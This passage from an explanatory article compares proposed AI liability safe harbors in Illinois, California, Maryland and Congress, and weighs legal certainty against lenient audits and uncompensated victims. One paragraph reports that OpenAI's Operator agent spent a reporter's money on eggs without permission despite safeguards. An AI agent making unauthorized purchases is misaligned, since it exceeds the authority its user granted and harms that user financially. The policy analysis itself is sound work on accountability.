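The plaintiff could rebut the presumption with evidence. The presumption probably would not change many cases, because the bill already requires a plaintiff to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A developer that can prove it reduced every foreseeable risk as far as possible has done more than reasonable care demands and should win without the presumption. The presumption also applies only to claims under the bill, so a plaintiff could still argue under the common law that frontier AI is abnormally dangerous.

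HB 712 would also help plaintiffs who were partly at fault. Maryland is one of five jurisdictions where a plaintiff who was even slightly careless usually recovers nothing in a negligence suit. The bill would instead reduce the award in proportion to the plaintiff's fault.

| | What the developer must do | What it gets | How it can lose the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 3444 (Illinois)** | Publish a protocol and a report; follow the protocol until release | No liability for critical harms | Intent or recklessness |
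| **RISE Act (Congress)** | Publish and update documentation | No liability for errors when licensed professionals use the model | Recklessness, fraud or outdated documentation |
| **SB 813 (California)** | Pass private audits | Affirmative defense to injury and property claims | Suspension or loss of the certificate |
| **HB 712 (Maryland)** | Test, reduce risks and disclose them | Presumption that the system is not defective | Contrary evidence from the plaintiff |

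### Certainty and standards

The main argument for safe harbors is that developers and their insurers would know in advance what the law requires. Negligence law has few agreed standards for AI safety, and a safe harbor can supply one. It can also reward developers for adopting that standard before anyone gets hurt, including in states where a lawsuit would take years.

A second argument for immunity is that it would encourage openness. A developer that writes down what could go wrong with its model creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so its lawyers may advise it to write less. Haykel reasons that a developer with immunity would be more willing to let auditors see its safety practices. This is plausible, but three states already require developers to publish safety frameworks without offering immunity, so legislators have less reason to grant it in exchange for transparency.

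The certainty a shield provides also depends on politics. California's gun makers lost their shield within about a year of winning a major case under it, and a developer that built its insurance around a state shield could lose its protection too.

### Paper compliance and unpaid victims

How well a safe harbor works depends on the conditions for qualifying. SB 3444 would have protected a developer with a vague protocol as fully as one with a demanding one. Audits are a better condition in principle, but Haykel warns that private auditors might compete for clients by being lenient. An audit could also go out of date within months, and the attorney general might lack the expertise to notice.

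He also doubts whether anyone yet knows how to write a standard that works. In February 2025, OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, even though OpenAI had designed safeguards to prevent that. A developer could meet every published standard and still release an agent that does something nobody expected.

Haykel also worries that careless or poor developers would not take part. The risk is smaller for a company with money, because it would remain liable under ordinary law if it stayed out. The risk is greater for a developer that could not pay a large judgment, since protection from lawsuits is worth little to it.

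Once a developer qualifies for full immunity, the threat of lawsuits gives it no financial reason to adopt a safeguard that the standard omits. A presumption like Maryland's preserves more of that incentive because a plaintiff can still point to the missing safeguard, but it gives the developer less certainty.

The injured person has the strongest complaint, because the developer chooses whether to seek the protection and she loses her claim without having a say. Congress also protected vaccine makers and nuclear plants, but it created funds or insurance pools to pay the people they hurt. None of the four AI proposals would create a fund. The RISE Act at least leaves the victim a professional to sue. Under SB 3444, the families in the warehouse accident might be able to sue only the software firm.

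The liability shields for gun makers offer little guidance on whether safe harbors make an industry safer, because neither Congress in 2005 nor California in 1983 asked gun makers to adopt new safety practices in return for protection. The gun cases do show how a shield affects victims. Congress ended the District of Columbia plaintiffs' claims after the plaintiffs had won on appeal, and it provided no other compensation.
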